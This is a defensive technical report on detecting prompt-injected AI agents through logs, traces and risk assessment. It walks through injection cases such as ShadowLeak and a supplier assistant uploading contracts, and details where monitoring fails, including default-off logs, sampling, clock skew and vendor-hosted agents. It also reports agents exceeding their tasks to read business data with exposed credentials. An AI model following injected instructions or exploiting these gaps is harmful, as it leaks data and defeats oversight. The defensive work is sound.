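Researchers have mostly tested the graph detectors on small teams of agents that discuss quiz questions. In the "prompt injection" tests for XG-Guard and INFA-Guard, some agents had misleading instructions from the start and tried to persuade the others of a wrong answer. These agents are more like dishonest colleagues than like agents that read a malicious e-mail halfway through their work. The tool attacks are more relevant because they come from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect injection.

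The tests also usually divide a conversation into rounds, but *When Agents Go Rogue* points out that real teams typically work asynchronously, with no common rounds. The web agent might finish 20 requests while the file agent is still on its first search. A detector would have to group messages by time or task instead, and that choice could change its scores. The paper also warns that many defences assume openly malicious text, while real attacks are becoming more subtle.

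Team size seems to be less of a problem, at least in simulation. Zhou and colleagues used INFA-Guard on teams of 20 and 50 agents without retraining it. After three rounds, it reduced the attack success rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in the smaller team and from 17.3% to 9.2% in the larger one.

AgentWorm attacks unmodified agent software and AScope records real operating-system events, so both come closer to real use. But the researchers chose the tasks and attacks, and none of these studies measures false alarms over weeks of ordinary work at a company. A company can measure them by running a detector on its own agents' messages before letting it block anything. Its staff would need to check the alerts by hand, including any about agents owned by suppliers or customers, whose internal logs the company may not be able to see.

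## Combining network and API records across hybrid clouds

A task's records can be scattered even when one company owns all the agents involved. In a hybrid cloud, a company does some of its computing in its own data centres and the rest in one or more public clouds, and each system logs only its own part of the task. To reconstruct a hijacked task, the company has to collect these records and work out which ones belong together.

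### Following one hijacked task

Suppose the supplier assistant runs on a server in the company's data centre. It uses a language model in Google Cloud and reads contracts from S3, Amazon's file storage service. As before, a hidden instruction in an e-mail makes it collect 14 contracts and upload them to docs-review.example.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Usual delay | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
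| Read the e-mail | Agent trace | Company | Seconds | The message text, unless the company chooses to keep it |
| Call the model | Gateway log | Company | Seconds | Steps that bypass the gateway |
| Get a credential for S3 | Identity log | Company's Amazon account | Minutes | What the assistant does with the credential |
| Read 14 contracts | Cloud audit log | Company's Amazon account | About five minutes | Reads of individual files, by default |
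| Look up docs-review.example | DNS log | Company | Seconds | The full web address and the task |
| Upload the contracts | Firewall flow log | Company | Seconds to minutes | The content and the program that sent it |

The biggest gap is in the storage records. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, records changes to the storage set-up by default, but the company has to turn on and pay for records of individual file reads. Google Cloud also leaves most of its data-access logs off by default. If nobody has changed these settings, the cloud audit log will not record the theft of the contracts.

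The combined records are useful for investigating this attack, but they also arrive too late to stop it. The assistant reads the last contract at 09:14:52 and starts the upload six seconds later. CloudTrail usually delivers a record about five minutes after the call, with no guarantee, so the read may not appear until about 09:20. If the assistant ran on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, the flow log could take even longer, because by default each record covers up to ten minutes and then takes another five or ten to arrive.

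### How to join the records

The company starts by converting every timestamp to UTC. It should sort the records by when each event happened, not when its record arrived, because a CloudTrail record that arrives late would otherwise seem to follow the upload. A flow record covers an interval, so it needs both a start and an end time.

Next, each agent needs a stable identity. CloudTrail records the credential used for each call, but the credential may not identify the agent. Software that requests a temporary credential from Amazon can give it a session name, such as "supplier-assistant-4821", where 4821 is the task number. CloudTrail then includes that name in the record of every call made with the credential.

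According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), client software should now include its name and version in every MCP request. This identifies the product but not the particular agent, and an attacker's program could give a false name.

The most precise link is a trace number that travels with each call. A common web standard defines a short text value called traceparent, which has four parts:

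- a version number
- a 32-character number for the whole task
- a 16-character number for the step that made the call
- a setting that shows, for example, whether the caller recorded the step

Each system that receives the value keeps the task number and creates a new step number for its own work. The records then form a tree in which each step points to the one that caused it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies where this value goes in a request. It uses the same name for the value as existing tracing software, so that different products can link their records.

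However, the software has to pass the number along. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. The number travels in the request body, so a gateway that reads only the MCP headers would miss it.

S3 returns a request ID with each response, and CloudTrail records the same ID. If the assistant's software saves this ID in its trace, an investigator can match each file read exactly to its CloudTrail record, even though S3 does not add the company's trace number to that record.

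Finally, the company has to map network addresses to workloads, meaning the programs or machines that used them. Cloud systems reuse addresses, so this map needs a history, as in this invented example:

| Address | From | To | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2.0.17 | 08:50 | 09:12 | Test server |
| 10.2.0.17 | 09:13 | 11:40 | Supplier assistant |
| 10.2.0.17 | 11:42 | Now | Payroll report |

An investigator who looked up the address at noon without this history would blame the payroll report for the upload.

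Monitors also need a record of past DNS lookups, because many AI services share IP addresses with unrelated sites. Canale and Soulis tested whether a monitor could identify a model provider from the domain names that a Windows computer had recently looked up. They ran 12 synthetic agents that each kept one connection open for six minutes. Windows discarded the names while the connections were still open, and the monitor could not identify any provider after 295 seconds. Logging every DNS answer as it arrives would avoid this problem.

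### What the joined records show

Each record of the hijacked task looks normal by itself.

| Record | On its own | With the other records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | The assistant read a supplier's e-mail | Outside content entered task 4821 |
| Cloud audit log | An approved identity read 14 contracts | The same task then fetched private data |
| DNS log | A server looked up a new domain | The domain was new to the company, and the lookup came six seconds after the last contract |
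| Flow log | The server uploaded about 2,390 KB | The upload was about the size of the 14 contracts |

Together, the records show the path from outside content to private data to an outside destination. The agent trace can also show that the employee asked only for a draft reply.

A shared task number greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 40% of harmless tasks read outside content, 15% read private files, and 50 a day contact a site that is new to the company. If these events are independent, about 6% of those 50 tasks, or three a day, do all three. The real number is probably higher, since a task that sends something to a new site may well need a private file.

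Without a task number, the monitor might have to join records by server and time. If the server handles 20 tasks in five minutes, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them reads private files, and at least one almost certainly reads outside content. About 48 of the 50 tasks would then look like possible thefts.

### How the join fails

If 20 agents share one service account (an account for software), CloudTrail records the same account for all of them. Session names can still separate the agents, but only if each one requests its own temporary credential instead of using a permanent key.

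Address translation causes similar confusion. Many companies put hundreds of machines behind one public address, and CloudTrail records that address as the source of every call. The company's firewall may log which public port each machine used, but CloudTrail doesn't record the port, so investigators can't use the firewall log to identify the machine that read the contracts.

Some flow logs include only a sample of the traffic, so a missing flow record is weak evidence that no connection took place. Suppose a sensor keeps one packet in 100. The stolen contracts take up about 1,700 packets, so the sensor would almost certainly record some of those packets. A password hidden in a web address might need only ten packets, and the sensor would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Google Cloud samples packets for its flow logs and, by default, also discards half of the resulting log entries.

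Clock errors can reverse the order of events. If the firewall's clock is a minute slow, the upload seems to start at 09:13:58, four seconds before the assistant read the e-mail. A rule that requires a read of outside content before an upload would then miss the attack. Trace numbers solve this within the agent trace, because each step records which step caused it, but flow records have no such link.

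An injection can also make an agent run a command that the tracing software doesn't cover. If the assistant uploads the files with a shell command instead of its web tool, that request will probably carry no trace number. A trace number also doesn't prove who sent a request, since any program can copy or invent one.

Recent changes to MCP make it harder to count calls. When a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again with a new ID. The client also repeats a request when a tool needs more information from the user. In both cases, a monitor that simply counts requests would count one action twice. But servers that keep state between calls now give the agent a reference to pass as an ordinary tool input, and a monitor that records these inputs can use the reference to group related calls.

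### A join by user and time

A Microsoft search query from Raae_ and Chavarria shows how loose a join can be without a task number. It looks for employees who may have sent sensitive files to an AI service, in three steps:

1. It finds connections to AI services from Office programs and web browsers.
2. It finds files with sensitive names or labels that somebody copied, created, modified or renamed.
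3. It matches the two by device and user, and keeps the pair if the latest event of each kind occurred within four hours of the other.

The query would match an employee who asks ChatGPT a question in the morning and edits a payroll file three hours later. It can also miss a real leak. If an employee copies a file at 09:00, sends it to ChatGPT a minute later and uses ChatGPT again at 17:00, the latest connection is eight hours after the latest file event, so the query excludes the pair.

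The query would be of little use for detecting a hijacked agent. It covers only Office programs and browsers, so it misses agents that run from the command line. It also doesn't count file reads, so it would not match an agent that opened 14 contracts without copying them. Raae_ and Chavarria nevertheless recommend running the query as a scheduled detection.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

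Records are easier to join when every product uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces and other telemetry, is developing a shared set of names for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's ID, name and version, the conversation ID, the model and the number of tokens. A "span" is the record of one operation, such as starting an agent or running a tool.

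Software can follow these conventions and still leave out much of what an investigator needs. It has to provide the agent's ID only if one applies, and the agent's name only if it is available. Recording the messages the model receives is optional because they may contain private data. With the default settings, a trace might show that the assistant read an e-mail but omit the instruction hidden in it.

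The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21, they still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release.

In version 1.37, OpenTelemetry replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name" (Greptime, 2026). It tells developers of existing software not to switch to new versions by default, so that their customers' searches keep working. A company with several products may therefore receive both names at once, and a search for one would miss records that use the other. The company should save the version with each record and convert old names to new ones before joining records.

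### The draft format for AI security events

OpenTelemetry's conventions are mainly for developers monitoring their software. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposes a format for security teams, meant to add information about AI to the event formats they already use.

| Purpose | OpenTelemetry | Iqbal's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | gen_ai.agent.id | agent_id |
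| Group one conversation | gen_ai.conversation.id | correlation_id |
| Link to an earlier event | Parent span | parent_event_id |
| Follow a team of agents | Trace ID | agent_chain_id |

The draft also has fields for the user, how the system identified that person, and the sensitivity of the data. These would help with thefts spread over several days. In one of Iqbal's examples, an agent makes harmless-looking queries over three days and then combines the answers into a confidential analysis. In another, it turns a 500 KB document into a 2 KB summary, so comparing the size of the upload with the size of the files would not reveal the theft.

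This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that lasts for up to six months. It is not an official standard. Iqbal, who works at the security company Zscaler, published it in December 2025, and it had an expiry date of June 25, 2026. The draft excludes prompt injection attacks from its scope and does not define how to detect them, though its fields could help link the actions that follow an injection.

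Iqbal reports more than 95% accuracy at identifying unmanaged AI software from network records. The test used 525 connections from 28 minutes of traffic at one company. The method identified all 57 connections from Cursor, an AI code editor, but Iqbal doesn't report the number of false alarms.

One sign was that Cursor made four requests in the same second, which Iqbal considers impossible for a person using a browser. But web pages often make many requests at once as they load, so this sign alone would flag a lot of normal browsing. The uploads in the test were part of Cursor's normal operation, not an attack.

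### Where to observe an agent

Session names and trace numbers help only with agents that the company has set up to provide them. Employees may install others without approval. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had at least one MCP server. To find unapproved agents, a company has to compare several places where it could observe them.

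| Place | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (a laptop or server) | The program, its user, the commands it runs and any local model | Agents on other machines or in some virtual machines |
| Network | Destinations, sizes and times, without installing software on each machine | The program, local models and laptops on other networks |
| Gateway | The account, model and tool behind each request it handles | Traffic that bypasses it and the agent's local steps |
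| Cloud audit log | Which identity read or changed a resource, from any location | What the agent read elsewhere and where it sent the data |

Canale and Soulis argue for starting at the endpoint. They built Agent Detector, a Windows program that runs every hour and looks for software that contacts a known AI service. It then checks whether that software runs commands, and searches the computer for signs such as agent settings and installed tools.

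The tests covered 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins" of test agents, made to show why behaviour alone is not enough. A twin runs the same program and commands as its agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI, such as a library of software packages.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
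| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Language runtime with a web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector avoided these errors by checking which service the program contacted.

The detector's perfect score is too favourable. Canale and Soulis counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most of five runs, and two agents appeared in only three. They also corrected the detector after it made errors on the same test. Because there were so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from 74% to 100%.

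Scanning seconds after the agents started also made them easier to detect. In 40 scans at random moments, the detector found an agent that worked on and off 15 times. An hourly scan would be less likely to find an agent that runs for five seconds. The detector also missed an agent inside a Linux virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

An endpoint program that records events continuously could catch short-lived agents. For example, it could raise an alert when a program looks up an AI provider's domain and then opens a command shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but did not test it. Their results show how well a company might find its agents, but none of their tests included a prompt injection, so they did not measure how well it could identify hijacked agents.

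### Vendors' claims about several clouds

Some security products are designed to do much of this work. Palo Alto Networks' *Analyze Risk in Network Traffic* describes a service that maps which applications contact which AI models and internet sites across cloud providers. It also links short-lived programs, which run only when needed, to their network addresses by finding their network interfaces on Amazon's cloud and their outgoing addresses on Microsoft's Azure.

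Such a map could help a company find an application that contacts an unexpected site. But the documentation gives no detection rate, false positive rate or comparison with another product. The service labels internet destinations as safe or unsafe, and a newly registered site might have no bad reputation yet. The company would also need other records of the task to establish why an application contacted a site.

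Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, says gateways miss any planning, file access or other work inside the agent's own software.

The published measurements cover smaller parts of the problem. Canale and Soulis tested one workstation, and Iqbal analysed one company's proxy log. The AScope study tested joining agents' messages with operating-system events. To evaluate a product for several clouds, a company could run its own test injections through two providers and count how many complete paths the product recovers. The test should include shared accounts and missing records, and measure false alarms on ordinary tasks.

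### Agents that run on a vendor's servers

Some agents never run on the company's computers or in its cloud accounts. Canale and Soulis exclude these agents from their study because an agent such as GitHub's cloud coding agent runs on remote machines and leaves nothing on the laptop for a detector to find.

ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware published in September 2025, shows how much a company can miss. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches websites and connected accounts to write a report. The attack worked in four steps:

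1. The attacker sent the victim an e-mail with hidden instructions.
2. The victim asked Deep Research to analyse recent messages in a connected Gmail account.
3. The agent read the hidden instructions and collected personal details from another e-mail.
4. It encoded the details, added them to a web address and opened that address with its own browsing tool.

The victim didn't have to open the e-mail or click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware made it public.

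In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request that started the leak, so the company had a chance to record it. In ShadowLeak, the request went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. The company's network would have carried only the employee's encrypted conversation with ChatGPT, and TLS inspection would have revealed the text of that conversation but not the agent's request.

| Record | Who could hold it | What it could show |
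|---|---|---|
| Incoming e-mail | Mail provider and company | The hidden instructions |
| Connection to ChatGPT | Company | That the employee used the service |
| Mailbox access | Mail provider | That a connected application read messages |
| Agent's steps and web requests | OpenAI | The hijacked step and the stolen data |

The mailbox record alone would not have been suspicious, because the employee had asked the agent to read e-mail. The decisive record was on OpenAI's side, so better clocks or trace numbers inside the company would not have helped.

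Before connecting a vendor's agent to company data, a security team should find out whether it can export records of the agent's tool calls with full URLs and timestamps, how quickly those records arrive, and how long the vendor keeps them. Without these records, the company can limit which accounts the agent may read, but it can't check where the agent sends what it finds.

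## Using detection records in continuing AI risk assessment

A risk assessment describes what could go wrong with an AI system, how likely that is and how much damage it would do. Companies often write one before launch, but an agent keeps changing afterwards. Suppose the company in the supplier example launched its assistant in January and then extended it.

| Month | Change | Effect on the risk |
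|---|---|---|
| January | Launch: the assistant reads suppliers' e-mail and saves drafts | An injection can spoil a draft, which an employee checks before sending |
| March | New data source: the shared files | An injection can reach the contracts but has no direct way to send them out |
| May | New tool: web requests | An injection can upload the contracts to an outside site |
| July | New model | The assistant may obey different injections, and its normal call counts change |

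Each change looks small, but by May the assistant meets all three conditions for data theft, and the January assessment covers only spoiled drafts. The company may not have made the change itself, since a vendor can replace the model and the operator of an MCP server can add a tool. Traffic records can reveal both, through a new model name in the gateway log or a new tool name in an MCP header.

Tests before launch have other limits. Most take place in controlled settings, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST. An AI system can respond differently to the same input on another day, and some models can tell when someone is testing them.

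### The assessment cycle

Detection records let a company repeat the assessment while the agents are working. One way to organise this is a cycle of seven steps.

| Step | Question | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents are running? | Share of agent traffic that matches a known agent |
| Exposure | Which agents could leak data? | Share of agents that can read outside content, read private data and send data out |
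| Events | How often do hijacks happen? | Confirmed hijacks, and recall on planted test injections |
| Speed | How quickly does the company find out? | Time from the first hijacked step to the alert |
| Consequence | What could an attacker take or change? | Everything the agent's account permits |
| Decision | Should the company accept, reduce or stop the risk? | The choice, who made it and when |
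| New baseline | What is normal after the decision? | Fresh counts for the changed agent |

The company could run the cycle every quarter, and immediately after an agent gains a tool, a model or a data source.

### Inventory and exposure

An inventory based on what employees report will miss the agents they installed without asking, so the company should compare it with traffic. Suppose its sensors record 200,000 connections to model providers in a week, and 174,000 of them (87%) match an agent on the company's register. The other 26,000 come from 15 laptops and a server that nobody has registered.

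This percentage can rise without the company explaining any more machines. If one registered coding agent makes 100,000 more connections the next week, the percentage rises to 91%, although the same 16 machines are still unexplained. The company should therefore count unexplained machines as well as connections. Even at 100%, the percentage covers only traffic that the sensors record, so it leaves out agents on a vendor's servers.

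For the next measure, suppose the register lists 40 agents. Thirty can read outside content, 24 can read private data and 15 can send data out, but only 10 can do all three, so the share is 25%. The count should use what each agent is permitted to do, not just what it has done, because an injection can make an agent use a tool for the first time. Traffic can still reveal errors in the register, such as when an agent listed as internal contacts an outside website.

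A team of agents needs a joint entry because the team can have all three exposures even when no single agent does, as in the four-agent version of the supplier example.

### Planting test injections

A company can't calculate recall from real attacks alone, because it doesn't know how many it missed. It can, however, calculate recall on test attacks that it plants itself. For example, the security team could send the assistant e-mails with hidden instructions to upload a folder of fake contracts to a site that the team controls.

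Suppose the team sends 250 such e-mails. The assistant follows the instructions in 100 of them, and the monitor raises an alert for 30 of those 100.

- The assistant's resistance is 150 of 250, or 60%.
- The monitor's recall is 30 of 100, or 30%. The 150 resisted injections don't count here, since they produced no hijacked step to detect.

With 100 hijacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 21% to 40%. A newer model might follow only five of the 250 instructions. That would be good for the company, but five hijacks are too few to measure recall. The team could then have a script make the hijacked calls in a test account.

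The result also depends on which attacks the team plants. The simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on AgentDrift caught most full hijacks but few partial ones, so a test with only full hijacks would have missed its main weakness. The team should include delayed and partial hijacks, and vary the wording and destination. If every test uses the same site, the monitor may learn to recognise that site, as ShieldNet may have learned its researchers' markers. Analysts who review alerts should not know which ones are tests, because an analyst who dismisses a correct alert also lets an attack through.

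### Measuring time to alert

Assessors should measure detection time from the first hijacked step. In the supplier example, the upload began 51 seconds after that step, so an alert had to arrive within that time to help stop the theft.

Suppose 12 of the 30 alerts in the planted tests arrived that quickly, and the median time for all 30 was four minutes. The median alone would be misleading because it leaves out the 70 hijacks that never raised an alert. A better summary is that the monitor warned before the upload in 12% of hijacks, warned late in 18% and gave no warning in 70%.

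A late alert still has some value because the company can revoke a stolen key, warn the supplier and remove the malicious e-mail before another agent reads it.

### Why a count of alerts is a poor measure of risk

Many security reports include a chart of alerts per month. Suppose a company raised its alert threshold at the start of July because analysts were getting too many false alarms.

| | June | July |
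|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 800 | 200 |
| Confirmed hijacks | 4 | 3 |
| Recall on planted tests | 60% | 30% |
| Estimated hijacks (confirmed ÷ recall) | About 7 | 10 |

Alerts fell by 75%, but the estimated number of hijacks went up. The estimates are very uncertain because they depend on few events. Even if the company knew its recall exactly, the 95% intervals would be about 2 to 17 hijacks in June and 2 to 29 in July. The company can't conclude that attacks increased, but it has no evidence that they decreased.

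Alert counts also change for reasons unrelated to attacks. A busy month produces more false alarms, and one hijack can set off an alert at every call. If the monitor scans text as well as actions, injection attempts that the agent resisted can also add alerts. These attempts are worth counting, but they caused no hijacked step.

A hijack should count as confirmed only when an investigator has found both the injected instruction and an action that served it. This excludes cases where an agent broke a rule without any attacker, which the company should count separately.

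### What it means to detect nothing

A company may confirm no hijacks at all. How reassuring that is depends on the number of sessions and the monitor's recall.

Let p be the true share of sessions that an injection hijacks, r the monitor's recall and n the number of sessions. The monitor detects a hijack in any one session with probability p × r, so the chance of detecting none in n sessions is:

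(1 − p × r)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, the answer is very close to:

p = 3 ÷ (n × r)

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. With 100,000 sessions and a perfect monitor, the bound is 3 in 100,000. With a recall of 0.30, it is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that recall, a company with 10,000 sessions a day could average one hijack a day and still have a 5% chance of detecting none in ten days.

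| Recall | Upper bound per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.77 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 14 |
| 0.033 | 91 |

The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. The row for 0.21 uses the low end of the confidence interval from the planted tests, a sensible precaution when recall was measured on only 100 cases.

The calculation assumes that the company knows its monitor's recall against real attacks. But an attacker may choose a method that the planted tests left out, or adapt to the monitor. The rows for 0.77 and 0.033 use the recall of Abbasi and colleagues' detector before and after they lengthened the injected tool results. If the monitor raised no alerts in either case, the bound would be 23 times higher at the lower recall.

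It also assumes sessions are independent. They often aren't, because one malicious document in a shared folder can hijack every session that opens it. In an extreme case, 100,000 sessions might fall into 1,000 groups of 100, with the sessions in each group either all hijacked or all safe. Even with a perfect monitor, the records would then contain only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound would rise to 3 in 1,000.

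Finally, n should include only sessions that the monitor covered. A week with no alerts adds no evidence if the log collector was broken that week.

### CERT-In's advisory on intrusions that nobody noticed

On October 15, 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had entered the live systems of Indian organisations without permission. According to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026), the agents belonged to AI companies running research and evaluations. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, by using credentials that organisations had left exposed in places such as public code repositories.

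None of the affected organisations detected the access. They learned of it only after the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) also reports that none had noticed, although Aryan's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that most had not.

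The advisory is evidence about detection, not prompt injection, since the reports don't attribute any of these incidents to injected instructions. It is relevant because a hijacked agent also tends to read data with valid credentials, which causes no visible damage. But it doesn't provide a detection rate, because CERT-In learned of these cases from the AI companies, and they might not include organisations that noticed and blocked an agent. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that the agency didn't name the developers or the victims, or give the number of exposed records.

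As part of its assessment cycle, a company can also track the share of confirmed incidents that it found itself. If outsiders reported all of the last five, an absence of alerts is very little evidence that no incidents occurred. Eurasia Review suggests an exercise in which defenders misuse a service credential, then measure which records it reaches and whether anyone notices the unusual reads. This exercise serves the same purpose as a planted injection, but for agents that the company doesn't own and so can't list in its inventory.

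CERT-In described a separate criminal campaign in which AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Some victims that had only partly fixed the weaknesses faced another attack within days. A company that reviews its alerts once a day could miss the whole attack, and one that waits for the next quarterly assessment could miss the second attack as well.

### Consequence, decision and new baseline

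The hijacked assistant took 14 contracts, but its account might be able to open 6,000. The assessment should use the larger number, because the next injection could make the assistant take all of them. The cloud audit log can help the company reduce that number. If the log shows that the assistant has opened only 200 of those files in a year of normal work, the company can probably remove its access to most of the others.

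Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 sessions a year, a theft costs $10,000, and the upper bound on hijacks is 1 in 10,000 sessions. There could then be up to ten hijacks a year. If the company can act on alerts quickly enough to stop the 12% of hijacks that raise one, up to 8.8 thefts a year would remain on average, costing $88,000. Having an employee approve each upload to an outside site might cost $2 for each of 2,000 uploads, or $4,000 a year.

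Approval would pay for itself if it prevented one theft every two and a half years, so the company can decide without a precise hijack rate. But employees need to read what they approve, because the benefit halves if they approve half of the malicious uploads.

When the company changes the agent, it has to restart its count of sessions. The 100,000 sessions without a detected hijack from before the assistant gained its web tool are almost no evidence of how often an injection could now use that tool. If the detector has a recall of 0.30 and finds no hijacks in 5,000 sessions with the new tool, the upper bound on the hijack rate is 3 ÷ (5,000 × 0.30), or 1 in 500. This is 20 times higher than before the change because it is based on one-twentieth as many sessions. The company could limit the assistant's uploads to a few approved sites while it collects more evidence.

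The new baseline should come from sessions that someone has checked. The planted tests also need repeating, because the earlier recall figure applies only to the old agent.

### What NIST asks for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the supplier example, inventory and exposure belong mainly under "map"; recall and time to alert under "measure"; and the decision under "manage". The framework includes monitoring of AI systems in use, but organisations choose which records and methods to use.

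The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues covers the practical difficulties of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Prompt injection fits best under security, but the records needed to detect it often come from operations.

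Several of the report's findings match problems in detecting hijacked agents. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, difficulty in setting baselines and thresholds, and logs scattered across distributed systems. Some did not know what their organisation planned to do after finding an anomaly. The report documents these gaps without setting requirements, so it does not prescribe traffic analysis or give targets for recall or time to alert.

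### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI for recruitment or credit decisions (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products (Annex I). An assistant that drafts replies to suppliers would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications could be, and an applicant could hide an injection in a CV.

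The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Provider | Keep identifying and reducing risks throughout the system's life |
| 12: logging | Provider | Build in automatic recording of events |
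| 26: use | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and keep its logs |
| 72: monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which Articles 9, 12 and 26 of the AI Act apply, to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for those covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late. A system in use before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

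Article 72 is not in the postponed part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as applying to some product-related systems from August 2, 2026. However, Article 72 monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028, so it is unclear how much a provider has to do before then. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

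The required records overlap with those in the assessment cycle. Under *Article 12*, logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new tool could qualify, depending on what it lets the agent do.

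According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the provider must monitor the system by collecting and analysing performance data throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this monitoring also covers interaction with other AI systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software. For a team of agents, the provider may therefore need to examine the messages the agents send each other.

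A confirmed hijack could give a deployer more urgent duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think normal use of the system presents a risk to tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and to suspend use. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

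None of these articles requires traffic analysis, a minimum recall, or a maximum time to alert. A provider could meet the logging duty using only records from inside the agent's software.

### Limits from privacy and employment law

An agent's traffic often also records the activity of the employee who uses it. Under the amended text of the European Union's AI Act, the rules on personal data and confidential communications still apply. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis for the monitoring, collect no more personal data than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them.

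Removing names from logs may not be enough to keep users anonymous, because Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions could help an outsider identify its user. Privacy law and contracts can also prevent a company from sharing its logs with a vendor, even when the vendor needs them to trace an injection.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. National law may go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

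The detector itself could also be a high-risk system. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the uses that Annex III covers. A monitor that scores agents is less likely to qualify as high-risk than one that keeps a baseline for each employee and reports who works at unusual hours. A company can make this classification less likely by scoring agent accounts and tasks, and by barring managers from using the results in performance reviews.

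Rules on keeping logs can conflict with rules on deleting them. CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If those logs contain every e-mail the agent read, the company may have to store a large amount of personal data for that long. The company can address this more easily when designing the log, for example by keeping the message text in a separate store with tighter access.
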